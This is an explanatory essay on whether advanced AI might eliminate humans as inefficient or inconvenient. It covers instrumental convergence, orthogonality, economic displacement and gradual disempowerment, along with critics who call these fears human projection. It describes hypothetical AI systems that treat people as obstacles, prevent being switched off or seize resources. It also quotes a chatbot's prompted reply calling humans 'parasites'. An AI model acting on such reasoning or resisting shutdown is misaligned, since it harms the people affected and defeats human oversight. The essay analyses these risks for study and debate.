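# Would AI Eliminate Humans for Being Inefficient or Inconvenient? Human-like Motives and Instrumental Convergence

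## What "inefficient", "inconvenient" and "motive" mean in extinction scenarios

Since at least the 1950s, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether machines that outthink people might one day take control from them, and some now argue that such machines could end human life. In popular versions of the idea, a superior intelligence would get rid of people because they are slow, wasteful and expensive to keep, or because they get in the way of something it is doing. Critics reply that this attributes human psychology to software, while defenders of the worry answer that the danger never depended on human psychology. Much of the disagreement depends on what "inefficient", "inconvenient" and "motive" mean.

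The worry reached the general news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10 per cent. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, recounts the episode in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*. The Axios explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from the same month, names two broad routes to catastrophe: people use very powerful AI as a weapon, or they lose control of it. An AI needs a reason of its own only on the second route, and the explainer covers how a rogue system might act in much more detail than why it would.

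PJ Media's opinion column *Hey, Siri! Why Would AI Want to Kill Humanity?* (2026) describes an exchange in which a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, whether AIs were going to kill everyone. Grok first reassured the user that they were not. When the user told it to play devil's advocate and be "super harsh", Grok described humans as "inefficient, emotional parasites draining resources better used for pure computation" and added that "your survival becomes an obstacle" once AI scales up. The second reply is a fair sample of the popular claim because it combines three largely unrelated complaints: people are contemptible, they use too many resources, and they get in the way. It is not evidence of what Grok would do, since the user requested both the opinion and the tone, and the columnist finds echoes of *Star Trek* and *The Matrix* in it.

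### Extinction, takeover and disempowerment

Most of these scenarios involve superintelligence, which CNA's commentary describes as AI more capable than humans. Walsh adds that solving particular problems very well is different from being more intelligent than a person in all domains. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is therefore not a superintelligence, but a system that could plan, invent and negotiate better than the best human specialists would be.

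Extinction, takeover and disempowerment are different outcomes, and one can happen without another. Extinction means that nobody is left alive. In a takeover, AI systems seize control of what shapes the world's future, such as armies, power grids, factories and governments, but they might keep people alive afterwards. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, with or without extinction. A cult that used AI to design a pathogen could cause extinction without any AI being in charge of anything. People might also hand over decisions gradually until they could no longer take them back, which would be disempowerment without anything that looked like a coup.

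Published odds of "doom" often blur these distinctions. Axios lists estimates of 99.99 per cent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 per cent from Musk, and 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, whose figure is for a "catastrophic outcome". It warns that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control. Some of the spread may therefore come from people answering different questions. The distinction matters here because an AI could have a reason to take control without having a reason to kill anyone.

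### Goals, drives and attitudes

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final goal. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes final goals as those to which an agent tailors everything else it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the book's website, they give the example of motorists, who have many destinations but nearly all stop for fuel at some point. The destination is the final goal and fuel is an instrumental one. The example also illustrates instrumental convergence, the claim that some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve a very wide range of final goals.

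The same behaviour can come from either kind of goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, observes that humans seem to value their own survival for its own sake, whereas an artificial agent might not, but might still keep itself running because it could then do more for its goal. He objects to Stephen Omohundro's earlier term "basic drives" for advanced AI because "drive" suggests a felt urge that willpower sometimes resists. He points out that many people with very different aims fill out tax returns, though nobody has a drive to do so.

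A human-like motive, by contrast, is a drive or attitude, such as contempt, resentment, fear of death or love of dominance, that plays the same role it does in human psychology. Such motives can lead to actions that a calculation of means and ends would not justify. A manager who despises a slow employee may sack him even when replacing him costs more than it saves.

Anthropomorphism is the assumption, made without further argument, that a non-human system thinks or feels as humans do. Bostrom's harmless example is "My car really didn't want to start this morning." He borrows a more instructive one from Yudkowsky: old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and never asked whether a giant insect would. Bostrom thinks that AI could be stranger than the insect. An alien would have evolved, so hunger,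 loyalty to its group or resentment of free-riders would not be very surprising in it, but an artificial mind need not care about any of those things for their own sake. Grok's word "parasites" is a complaint about free-riders, so it implies the kind of motive that a social animal would have and a machine might lack. However, Bostrom was writing in 2012, before developers trained chatbots on enormous quantities of human prose. Somebody who produces evidence that such a system has picked up resentment from its training may be wrong but is not anthropomorphising, because they are offering an argument.

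Bostrom's view rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. His examples are a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and one whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi forever. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals in memory, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

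Bostrom argues that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else it takes to grasp moral truths, so a highly intelligent system might not see that killing people is wrong. He can accept that moral truths exist, and even that anyone who fully grasps them will act on them. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

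The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which goals developers are likely to produce. Bostrom says explicitly that it does not make any particular goal easy to build in. People usually cite the thesis against the hope that intelligence brings kindness, but it is equally an argument against the "superior being" version of the popular claim, because it implies that intelligence does not bring disdain for the less intelligent either.

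That leaves indifference, which means giving human survival no weight, for or against. The standard example is Bostrom's machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In Walsh's retelling, the AI does not hate anyone, but people are made of atoms that could be paperclips. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies likewise describes the issue as "not malice, but indifference".

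### Four reasons to clear a town

Suppose a powerful AI system sets out to build a data centre. When it finishes, the data centre stands on the site of a former town, and the town's ten thousand people are dead. Someone who sees only this outcome could explain it in at least four ways.

In the contempt case, the AI despises the inhabitants for being slow and wasteful, and it wants to get rid of them as an end in itself. It would do so even if an empty plain next door were just as good for building.

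One explanation is that an AI would eliminate people because it had a better use for their resources. By its own measure, the land, water and electricity that keep ten thousand people alive would yield more if they went into computation. This would give it no reason to displace a town if an empty plain served equally well. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that an AI would bother to keep humanity only if humanity were the best way to achieve some preference it has, and that for almost any preference humanity is not. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* takes the other side, arguing that human demands are small beside the energy available to an advanced civilisation, and that machines would prefer space to a damp planet because they work best in a cold vacuum. The two sides disagree about quantities, and neither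 mentions how an AI feels about people.

In the *interference* scenario, the AI expects humans to obstruct its project or switch it off. Walsh finds the prospect of obstruction reassuring. He argues that turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission, interest groups would go to court, activists would stand in front of the bulldozers, and intelligence alone does not give a system the power to get past them. He may well be right about systems without that power, but for a system that has it, these obstacles are reasons to deal with the people first. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* describes alignment researchers as concerned about a system that treats humans as an obstacle to its assigned objective and might, for instance, prevent them from switching it off.

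*Side effects.* The AI builds beside the town, and its cooling plant drains the only river, which kills the inhabitants. The AI never decides anything about them or plans their deaths. If the cheapest design had happened not to drain the river, they would all have lived.

Bostrom distinguishes between humans as threats and humans as resources in one footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Humans' ability to resist is relevant only to whether they are threats.

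Indifference is the whole of the fourth explanation, but it also does quiet work in the second and third, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let $G$ be what the AI gains by using the town's site and not the next best one, after subtracting anything useful the inhabitants would have done for it. Let $R$ be the loss it expects from their interference if they stay, $C$ the cost of removing them, $N$ their number and $w$ the weight it gives to each life. Removing them pays, by the AI's measure, when

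$$G + R > C + wN.$$

Contempt makes $w$ negative, so the AI can gain from removing people even if the site is worthless and the people are harmless. Indifference makes $w$ zero, so any gain above the cost of removal is enough reason to remove them. A positive $w$ gives people some protection, but a large enough $G$ or $R$ still outweighs it. The cost and interference cases therefore require only that the AI care too little about people relative to what it stands to gain, even if it cares somewhat. In the side-effects case, the AI is choosing between designs rather than deciding whether to remove people, and it gives no weight to the deaths each design would cause.

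### Which words go with which reason

"Inefficient" can be an insult that ranks people below machines, or a claim about how much they produce from the resources they use. Efficiency is a ratio of output to input, so the claim is incomplete until somebody says what the output is and who wants it. Bostrom makes this point about technology, arguing that whether a technique is better depends on whose final values are used to judge it. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers whose skills they made worthless may have had good reasons to oppose them. A person is a very inefficient way of multiplying large numbers, but it is hard to see what would be a more efficient source of human company for an AI whose final goal included it.

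"Inconvenient" is even looser. It can mean that people use resources the AI could use, that they can interfere by switching it off, or that they live where its actions have side effects. RealClearMarkets' *AI's HAL 9000 Problem and What It Portends for the Future* (2026) includes the line "Humans, inconveniently, are constraints" in a passage about optimisers that stop taking orders. In optimisation, a constraint is anything that limits the available options, including a shortage of land or a veto, so the line fits either of the first two meanings.

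The explanations differ in whether the AI would still have a reason to act if it had no emotions or attitudes towards humans, only a goal and beliefs about the world. This test sorts them better than the adjectives do. Without contempt, the AI in the contempt case has no reason to touch the town. In the cost and interference cases, it keeps its reason, which was a goal plus a belief about land or switches. In the side-effects case, it also keeps its reason to build, which was the only reason it had. Applying the test to Grok's harsh reply removes "emotional parasites" but leaves the claims that the resources would achieve more as computation and that human survival is an obstacle.

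This test works only if the remaining goal has no hostility written into it. An AI whose final goal was "eliminate wasteful people" would technically pass, but we would then need to ask who gave it that goal. The test also excludes kindness along with contempt. It identifies explanations that don't need a human-like motive, but it doesn't show that a real system, which might have some trained concern for people, would act on them. Each surviving explanation also depends on beliefs that might be false, such as the belief that using land where people live is easier than using empty land nearby.

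### Wanting without feeling

When people in this debate say that an AI "wants" a data centre, they often mean only that it behaves so as to get one. Under the definition in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, an AI wants something "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that thing about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

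Saying that an AI has a goal does not imply that it is conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They guess that present systems probably have no subjective experience and that a superintelligence would not need any, just as a robot arm can lift things without the blood a human arm needs. Their argument does not depend on these guesses. In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, Cashmore (2026) draws on Darwin to argue that a living thing can survive without consciously wanting to, and that an unfeeling system that rewrote its own code to compete for resources could likewise develop tendencies towards self-preservation.

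Some readers reject even the thin sense of wanting. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that a crafty sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences at all. A commenter on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes a more specific complaint. A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, so on the behavioural definition it wants to win. But if the opponent tips over the board, the program does nothing about it, so its wanting doesn't extend beyond the game. Another commenter accuses the essay of switching between definitions. If a system "wants" something only in the sense that it proposes good strategies when prompted, then a different prompt changes what it wants, and the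 usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do that.

The complaint is much stronger against some of the reasons for clearing the town than against others. A planner that drops the data centre as soon as its operator cancels the order gains nothing by silencing the people who are petitioning for cancellation, so the interference explanation applies only to a system that also wants to keep its task from being cancelled. The side-effects explanation doesn't depend on that, because a perfectly obedient planner that nobody had told about the river would still drain it.

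## The economic argument: could humans earn their keep beside more productive machines?

In the data-centre example, one explanation was that the AI had a better use for the town's land, water and electricity. A market could produce much the same result without any AI planning to remove anyone. If a data centre earns more from a hectare or a kilowatt-hour than the residents can, its owner will outbid them and they will have to move, and if this happens everywhere, they will have nowhere to move to. This is the cost version of the inefficiency argument, and it has four premises:

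1. Machines come to do every kind of work that people do, and they use fewer resources to do it.
2. People and machines need the same energy, land and materials.
3. What people can earn falls below subsistence cost, which is the resources it takes to keep one person alive.
4. Nobody pays the difference.

Let $w$ be what a person earns by working, $k$ what they receive from property, $t$ what other people give them (through taxes, charity or family) and $s$ the subsistence cost. The person can survive as long as

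$$w + k + t \ge s.$$

The claim about earnings, like most of the economic debate, concerns only $w$. Extinction would require the whole sum to fall short for everyone.

### Moravec's robots and the fate of horses

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in his book *Robot*, which Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, quoted in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Moravec compared robots to the northern placental mammals that entered South America after the Panama isthmus rose. With slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, they displaced nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and people who could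 not afford the necessities of life would die out.

The word "incidentally" matters because the robot firms are bidding against one another, and people lose out because they need the same goods. The firms don't need to have any opinion about humans. Moravec combines two mechanisms here, since the marsupials weren't displaced by rising prices, but the price mechanism would work even if no robot ever reproduced or evolved.

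He also noted that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robot industries and support people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". So he accepted the first three premises but thought the fourth might be false for some time. Joy reports that he still expected robots to succeed humanity in the end.

More recent writers use horses as their example. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that the horse population fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910. A few horses survived because they were still useful, and others because people were fond of them. The page adds that the population would have fallen further if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper to own and more fun to ride.

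Horses' work stopped covering their keep, although they could pull as well as before. Feed even became cheaper, as the economics blogger Noah Smith points out in the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, but urban land for stables and the human time needed to look after horses became too valuable to use for them.

This is good evidence that a worker's output can fall below the cost of maintaining the worker, but much weaker evidence that nobody pays the difference. A horse owned nothing, so its $k$ was zero, and its $t$ depended entirely on whether some human liked it. People own land, factories and, at present, the machines that might replace them, and they write the laws on who gets what.

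### What comparative advantage does and does not guarantee

Economists usually reply that people would keep their jobs even if machines were better at everything. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues this with an example he traces back through textbooks to Paul Samuelson. A venture capitalist called Marc types faster than his secretary, but he still pays the secretary to type so that he can spend the time making deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing. Someone has a comparative advantage in producing a good if they give up less of other goods to produce it than someone else would, even if they are worse at producing everything. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, because a person who is bad at all jobs is still less bad at some than at others.

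Suppose an economy makes two goods, A and B, and an AI unit and a person can each produce the following amounts.

| Producer | Amount of A | or amount of B | A given up for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unit, using 1 kWh | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person, working one hour | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The AI is far better at both, but the person should make B. If the person spends an hour on B instead of A, the economy loses 2 A. The AI can then make one fewer B and use the 0.01 kWh saved to make 10 A. This leaves the economy with the same amount of B and 8 more A. The gain doesn't depend on the person being good at either task, and would exist even if the AI were a million times more productive, as long as the two numbers in the last column of the table were different.

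However, no buyer will pay more for one B than it costs to get one from the AI, which is 0.01 kWh if electricity is the AI's only cost. Eight hours of work therefore earn at most 0.08 kWh. A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day contains about 2.3 kWh, and farming, housing and clothes require more energy. The person has a comparative advantage and the economy gains from their work, but they can't earn enough to feed themselves.

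There is no contradiction here, because comparative advantage only describes how to divide work between producers who already exist. It doesn't address whether the resources that sustain one of them would produce more elsewhere. In the example, the 2.3 kWh in the person's food would let the AI make 230 B, while the person makes eight. The AI can't use food directly, but a field that grows wheat could hold solar panels instead. An owner who cared only about output would stop feeding the person, for the same reason that hauliers stopped feeding horses. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes a milder version of this argument, that people could keep their comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages.

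### How scarce would computing have to be?

Smith has a better answer to this than "everyone has a comparative advantage in something". The ceiling of 0.01 kWh holds only if anyone who wants another B can run another AI for the price of the electricity. If computing capacity is scarce, an hour of AI time costs whatever it could earn in its best alternative use.

Smith gives the example of some computing power that could produce \$1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor would produce \$200. The same computing power could produce \$2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it in the clinic would give up \$1,000 of value, so it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and let the human see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

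In the example with A and B, let $m$ be the full price of AI time divided by the price of the energy it uses. With no scarcity at all, $m$ is 1. The most a person can earn in an eight-hour day is then $0.08m$ kWh, and this covers food when

$$m \ge \frac{2.3}{0.08} \approx 29.$$

So AI time would have to cost about 29 times as much as its energy before a day's pay could buy a day's food, even if food cost no more than the energy in it. This favourable case assumes that B sells for as much as the AI would charge. If people make more B than buyers want at that price, the price can fall until one B is worth only 2 A, when people might as well make A themselves. In that case $m$ has to reach about 144. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the wage depends on how far the price of AI time rises above the price of energy, which having a comparative advantage doesn't determine.

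Smith thinks that no amount of abundance can undo his argument, because as AI gets more plentiful, society gets richer, richer people want more from AI, and the value of its best uses goes up "without limit". But a finite supply seems to guarantee only that AI time has some price, not that the price is 29 times the cost of energy. If firms can keep adding AI units, they will do so until the last one earns only what it costs to build and run. Growing demand would keep the price above that level only if something stopped supply from catching up.

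The difficulty of making chips is the obvious candidate for a limit on the supply of computing. Smith cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a semiconductor plant doubles every four years. Energy prices have not changed much over time, so he infers that something other than energy limits the supply. But a plant that costs twice as much still makes computing cheaper if it produces ten times as much computing power. A May 2026 article on the economics site Econlib cites a Stanford report that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024.

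The same article argues that such falls can't continue. Today's transistor gates sit about 48 nanometres apart and the narrowest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres wide, so the article concludes that chips can get only about 140 times denser. That looks too low, because 140 is a ratio of widths and manufacturers pack transistors over an area, so the limit should be closer to 140 squared. Transistors also didn't shrink by anywhere near a factor of 280 in those two years, so most of the fall in cost must have had other causes. The cost of computing may well have a lower limit, but we can't calculate it from how narrow a gate can be.

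The effect on wages also depends on what is scarce. A shortage of something only machines need, such as chips, raises $m$ and protects wages. An energy shortage doesn't protect people, because it makes food more expensive as well as AI. Smith accepts this and says that if more energy could simply become more computing, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". In the preface to his 2026 repost, he says that he never claimed jobs were guaranteed, that the real economic danger is AI taking the land and energy people need, and that he would like some legal limit on data centres. Such a limit would protect wages as effectively as a chip shortage for as long as it stayed in force.

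Steve Newman had already objected to this in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to the original post. He writes that once people and machines compete for the same inputs, Smith is relying on politics rather than economics to keep people alive. He also lists problems with employing people that the simple example leaves out. Explaining a job to a person might take longer than having an AI do it, the tasks left for people might change faster than they can retrain, and people might waste materials. In the example with $m$ at 29, one B is worth 0.29 kWh, so a person who spoils 0.3 kWh of materials for each B would not be worth employing even unpaid. One of his readers answers that AI time might be so expensive that buyers put up with these problems. That is possible, but it again requires a very large $m$.

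### What the formal models add

In their 2017 working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz worried that machines could come to dominate human labour and lead to a Malthusian outcome, in which incomes sink to subsistence or below. They also argued that under plausible conditions taxes could compensate the people who would otherwise lose.

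Smith summarises a later model from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any task people can). In the model, people can do very well as long as some tasks remain that only they can do. Machines make everything else cheap, so the remaining human tasks limit the output of the whole economy and are highly paid. When machines take over the last of these tasks, human labour abruptly goes from complementing machines to being a poor substitute for them, and wages drop a long way, though not to zero. Over the long run, scarce energy or land could push wages down further, and AI-driven innovation could push them up. If the model is right, a long period of rising wages would be little evidence about what happens after full automation, because the model predicts both the rise and the later drop.

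In a 2025 model by Restrepo, as summarized by Econlib, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate a person's skills. This generalizes the 0.01 kWh ceiling. Pay would rise or fall with that cost, but the model doesn't imply that people would starve.

Two papers from 2026 are more encouraging about the period before that. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) starts with the fall in workers' share of American national income, from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Wages can still rise when this share falls, because the average wage is workers' share multiplied by output per worker. If the share falls from 60 to 50 per cent while output per worker grows by half, the average wage rises by a quarter. The paper proves that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. It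 estimates that more automation would currently raise average wages, though perhaps not in every sector. Maintaining wages would be much harder near full automation, because if workers' share fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, output per worker would have to grow fiftyfold to keep the average wage the same.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) addresses that limit. It writes the share of tasks that still require people as $1-\beta(t)$ and lets it shrink towards zero. At the same time, AI makes people more productive at the tasks they keep, represented by the term $a(t)^{\theta}$, where $a(t)$ measures how well AI augments human work. Roughly, if the remaining tasks halve and people's productivity in them doubles, the two changes cancel out, and a growing stock of capital can also help. Labour income therefore need not disappear even if the share of human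 tasks does. The paper gives a condition under which labour income stays "bounded away from zero", meaning that it never falls below some fixed positive amount, but that amount could still be too small to live on.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett that puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly 33 per cent within 20 years and 67 per cent within a century. The paper attributes these figures to economic models. Such odds also depend on how likely someone thinks the models' assumptions are, so they are better read as one analyst's judgement than as a modelling result.

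### Who would pay the difference?

Suppose the pessimists are right and the wage $w$ falls to almost nothing. Children, most pensioners and many disabled people already earn little or nothing by working, and they live on property, tax-funded support and help from their families. Very low wages would therefore not be enough to cause extinction, and how close they would bring us to it depends on $k$ and $t$.

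Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people will stop earning wages but finds the case for economic disempowerment unconvincing. He argues that if humans own the machines and the machines earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to humans. If AIs do earn wages, competition might push those wages down to what it costs to run the AIs, because it is easy to make more of them. If it didn't, governments could tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and distribute the money. He concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and he expects economic power to become severely concentrated, but he doesn't expect everyone to be disempowered.

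Growth strengthens this reply considerably. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions growth rates of 25 per cent a year or more. At that rate output grows about ninefold in ten years, so payments that took a fifth of output at the start would take about 2 per cent a decade later. This works only if the price of what people need doesn't rise as fast as output. Moravec expected that it would, because he thought the robot industries would be bidding for the same matter, energy and space. If land and energy became nine times as expensive, payments that kept up with those prices would still take about a fifth of output, and people living on a fixed income from savings would be in serious trouble.

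Governments may also choose not to pay. Smith thinks this is unlikely, because in practice societies don't let most of their members starve while a few own everything. But he gives two cases that count against this view. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Historians also think that growing crops for export worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late nineteenth century. India's colonial government did not answer to the people who were dying, which is probably more relevant here than the export crops.

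Joy's essay contains a darker version of the same worry. He quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that he found in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski wrote that if people keep control of the machines, a tiny elite will hold that control and everyone else will become "a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might kill them, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out. The contempt in this scenario comes from humans. The scenario also stops short of extinction, because the elite survives.

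### Gradual disempowerment

To show that low wages could lead to the end of humanity, one must explain why $k$ and $t$ would fail for everyone, including owners and voters. The best-known attempt is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025). Its central idea is that institutions look after people partly because they depend on them, and that AI could end this dependence.

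The process begins when firms replace workers, and later managers, with AI systems that do the job better or more cheaply. Firms that refuse lose customers to those that don't. A state that depends on taxing its citizens' work has a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Once it depends on taxing AI profits instead, Kulveit and colleagues think it has little incentive to make sure citizens are represented. The same AI systems also give states more influence over culture and behaviour than ever before, which could make it harder for people to organise and resist.

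Culture also loses a safeguard. As Davidson restates the point, a society could never drift too far towards customs that made its people unproductive or got them killed, because it needed them to work. Once machines do the work, a society can adopt such customs and still prosper. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the political endpoint as an effective bureaucratic state run by AI, in which people no longer take part democratically. Each change makes the others harder to reverse, since people without income have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to defend their income. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of control to be global and permanent. They think it could plausibly end in extinction, because human life takes a substantial amount of the world's resources.

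In the town by the river, for example, the council now has good reason to keep water flowing to the residents, who vote and pay most of the taxes. Suppose the data centre comes to pay nearly all the taxes, while AI systems draft the water plan, advise the councillors and answer the residents' complaints. In a dry year, the water could then go to the cooling plant without any human or machine wishing the residents harm.

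This version of the argument doesn't require AI to have any motive towards humans, or to want anything at all. Each system can do exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. Every transfer of resources could also be legal, unlike in the case where an AI takes them by force instead of trading for them. In a line that Davidson quotes from their longer paper, Kulveit and colleagues write that human decision-making might come to look like "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized", but it would look that way to institutions and the people who run them, not to the AIs.

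Davidson replies to that line that they would have a point. He compares it to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and he thinks that handing decisions to AI could be very good for people if the AI is on their side. His main objection is to the last step, from most people losing power to everyone losing it. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would still hold formal power, and there are few enough of them to strike a deal. If developers have solved alignment, these leaders would also have truthful AI advisers who could warn them that they were about to lose power. In notes he describes as very rough, Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also points out that a slow process leaves time to respond. His structural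 point is a good one, because competition explains why workers lose influence much better than it explains why the winners do.

One answer is that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, though he has very little say in how the government spends it. A president who signs whatever the state's AI systems put in front of him might end up in a similar position. But English kings lost their powers through open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II lost his throne in 1688. If those precedents hold, the people in charge would notice they were losing power and fight back.

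Davidson also tries to build the strongest version of the argument he criticises. He imagines around twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, with AI systems that don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned with human interests. People who hand more control to these systems get ahead of their neighbours. They come to believe that it is fine for an AI to spend resources on its own projects, and they prefer advisers who play down the long-term downsides. More careful people keep their savings and stay doubtful, but they become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but it requires a moderate degree of misalignment to persist, and he doubts that it would when millions of AI systems could be working on the alignment problem.

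Jedlička makes a sociological objection, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the kind that would slow the process down. Their society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies, he says, argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change course. He borrows the historian Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. He expects major conflict over AI long before the process nears its end, possibly because people expect it to get there.

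He is surely right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete. It is less clear that opposition would succeed, because much of its strength has come from the economic need for people, which AI might remove. Workers can strike while employers need them, and taxpayers can refuse to pay while the state needs their money, but people who live on transfers from AI profits can do neither. People will have much more bargaining power if the conflict comes while most of them still have jobs.

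## The objection that these motives are human projections

A firm that outbids a town for its water needs no opinion of the residents, and neither does a state that stops depending on their taxes. A story in which an AI decides for itself to get rid of people is different, because the storyteller has to give the AI a reason. Many critics think that storytellers have been giving it their own. Their argument goes roughly like this:

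1. Natural selection gave humans their drives to dominate, compete and survive.
2. Natural selection does not produce AI systems. Engineers design and train them.
3. Intelligence alone supplies no such drives.
4. So nobody has grounds to expect these drives in an AI, and extinction scenarios that rely on them are unfounded.

Critics disagree about whose psychology people project onto AI. Some name dominant males, others technology executives, and others evolved creatures in general. If the objection succeeded, a broader answer would remove more of the worry about extinction.

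### Alpha males, elephants and jet planes

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Like Bostrom, he holds that intelligence doesn't determine goals. He attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate, rather than to intelligence itself. He finds it telling that few people who predict AI catastrophe imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

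Three years later, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker attacked the analogy behind many of these stories, that because humans domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, a more intelligent AI will do the same to us. By that reasoning, he writes, jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, should someday swoop down and seize our cattle. A designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos, American comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

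Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the evolutionary part of this objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American essay. They argue that intelligence in animals is an adaptation, like horns or claws. It evolved because it helped animals survive, so it always comes with a survival instinct. AI systems did not evolve this way, so in them, they say, "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

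Part of their evidence is that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The two sexes are presumably about equally clever, so the difference seems to come from competition for mates. This is decent evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a love of dominance, but it isn't evidence about the drive to survive, since female elephants still look for water and run from danger. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, writing for Human Progress, repeats Pinker's joke that we know of one advanced intelligence that isn't bent on conquest ("They're called women"), but concedes in a footnote that women have a strong instinct for self-preservation and don't let other people tamper with their goals. Similarly, an AI with no desire for dominance could still want resources such as the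 town's river.

The argument also rules out only one source of dangerous behaviour, so its conclusion depends on the further assumption that nothing else would produce the same behaviour. Pinker's jets didn't evolve, yet they have wings, as eagles do, because wings help them fly. They have no appetite for cattle, which wouldn't help. The question is whether protecting oneself and gathering resources are more like the wings or the appetite. People who worry about AI think they are like the wings, because they help a system achieve its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point about self-protection with the line "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

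The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made the related point that the argument for risk starts from the claim that power is useful for achieving goals, not from the fact that humans seek power. The claim about usefulness may be wrong, but an account of how primates came to love power doesn't refute it.

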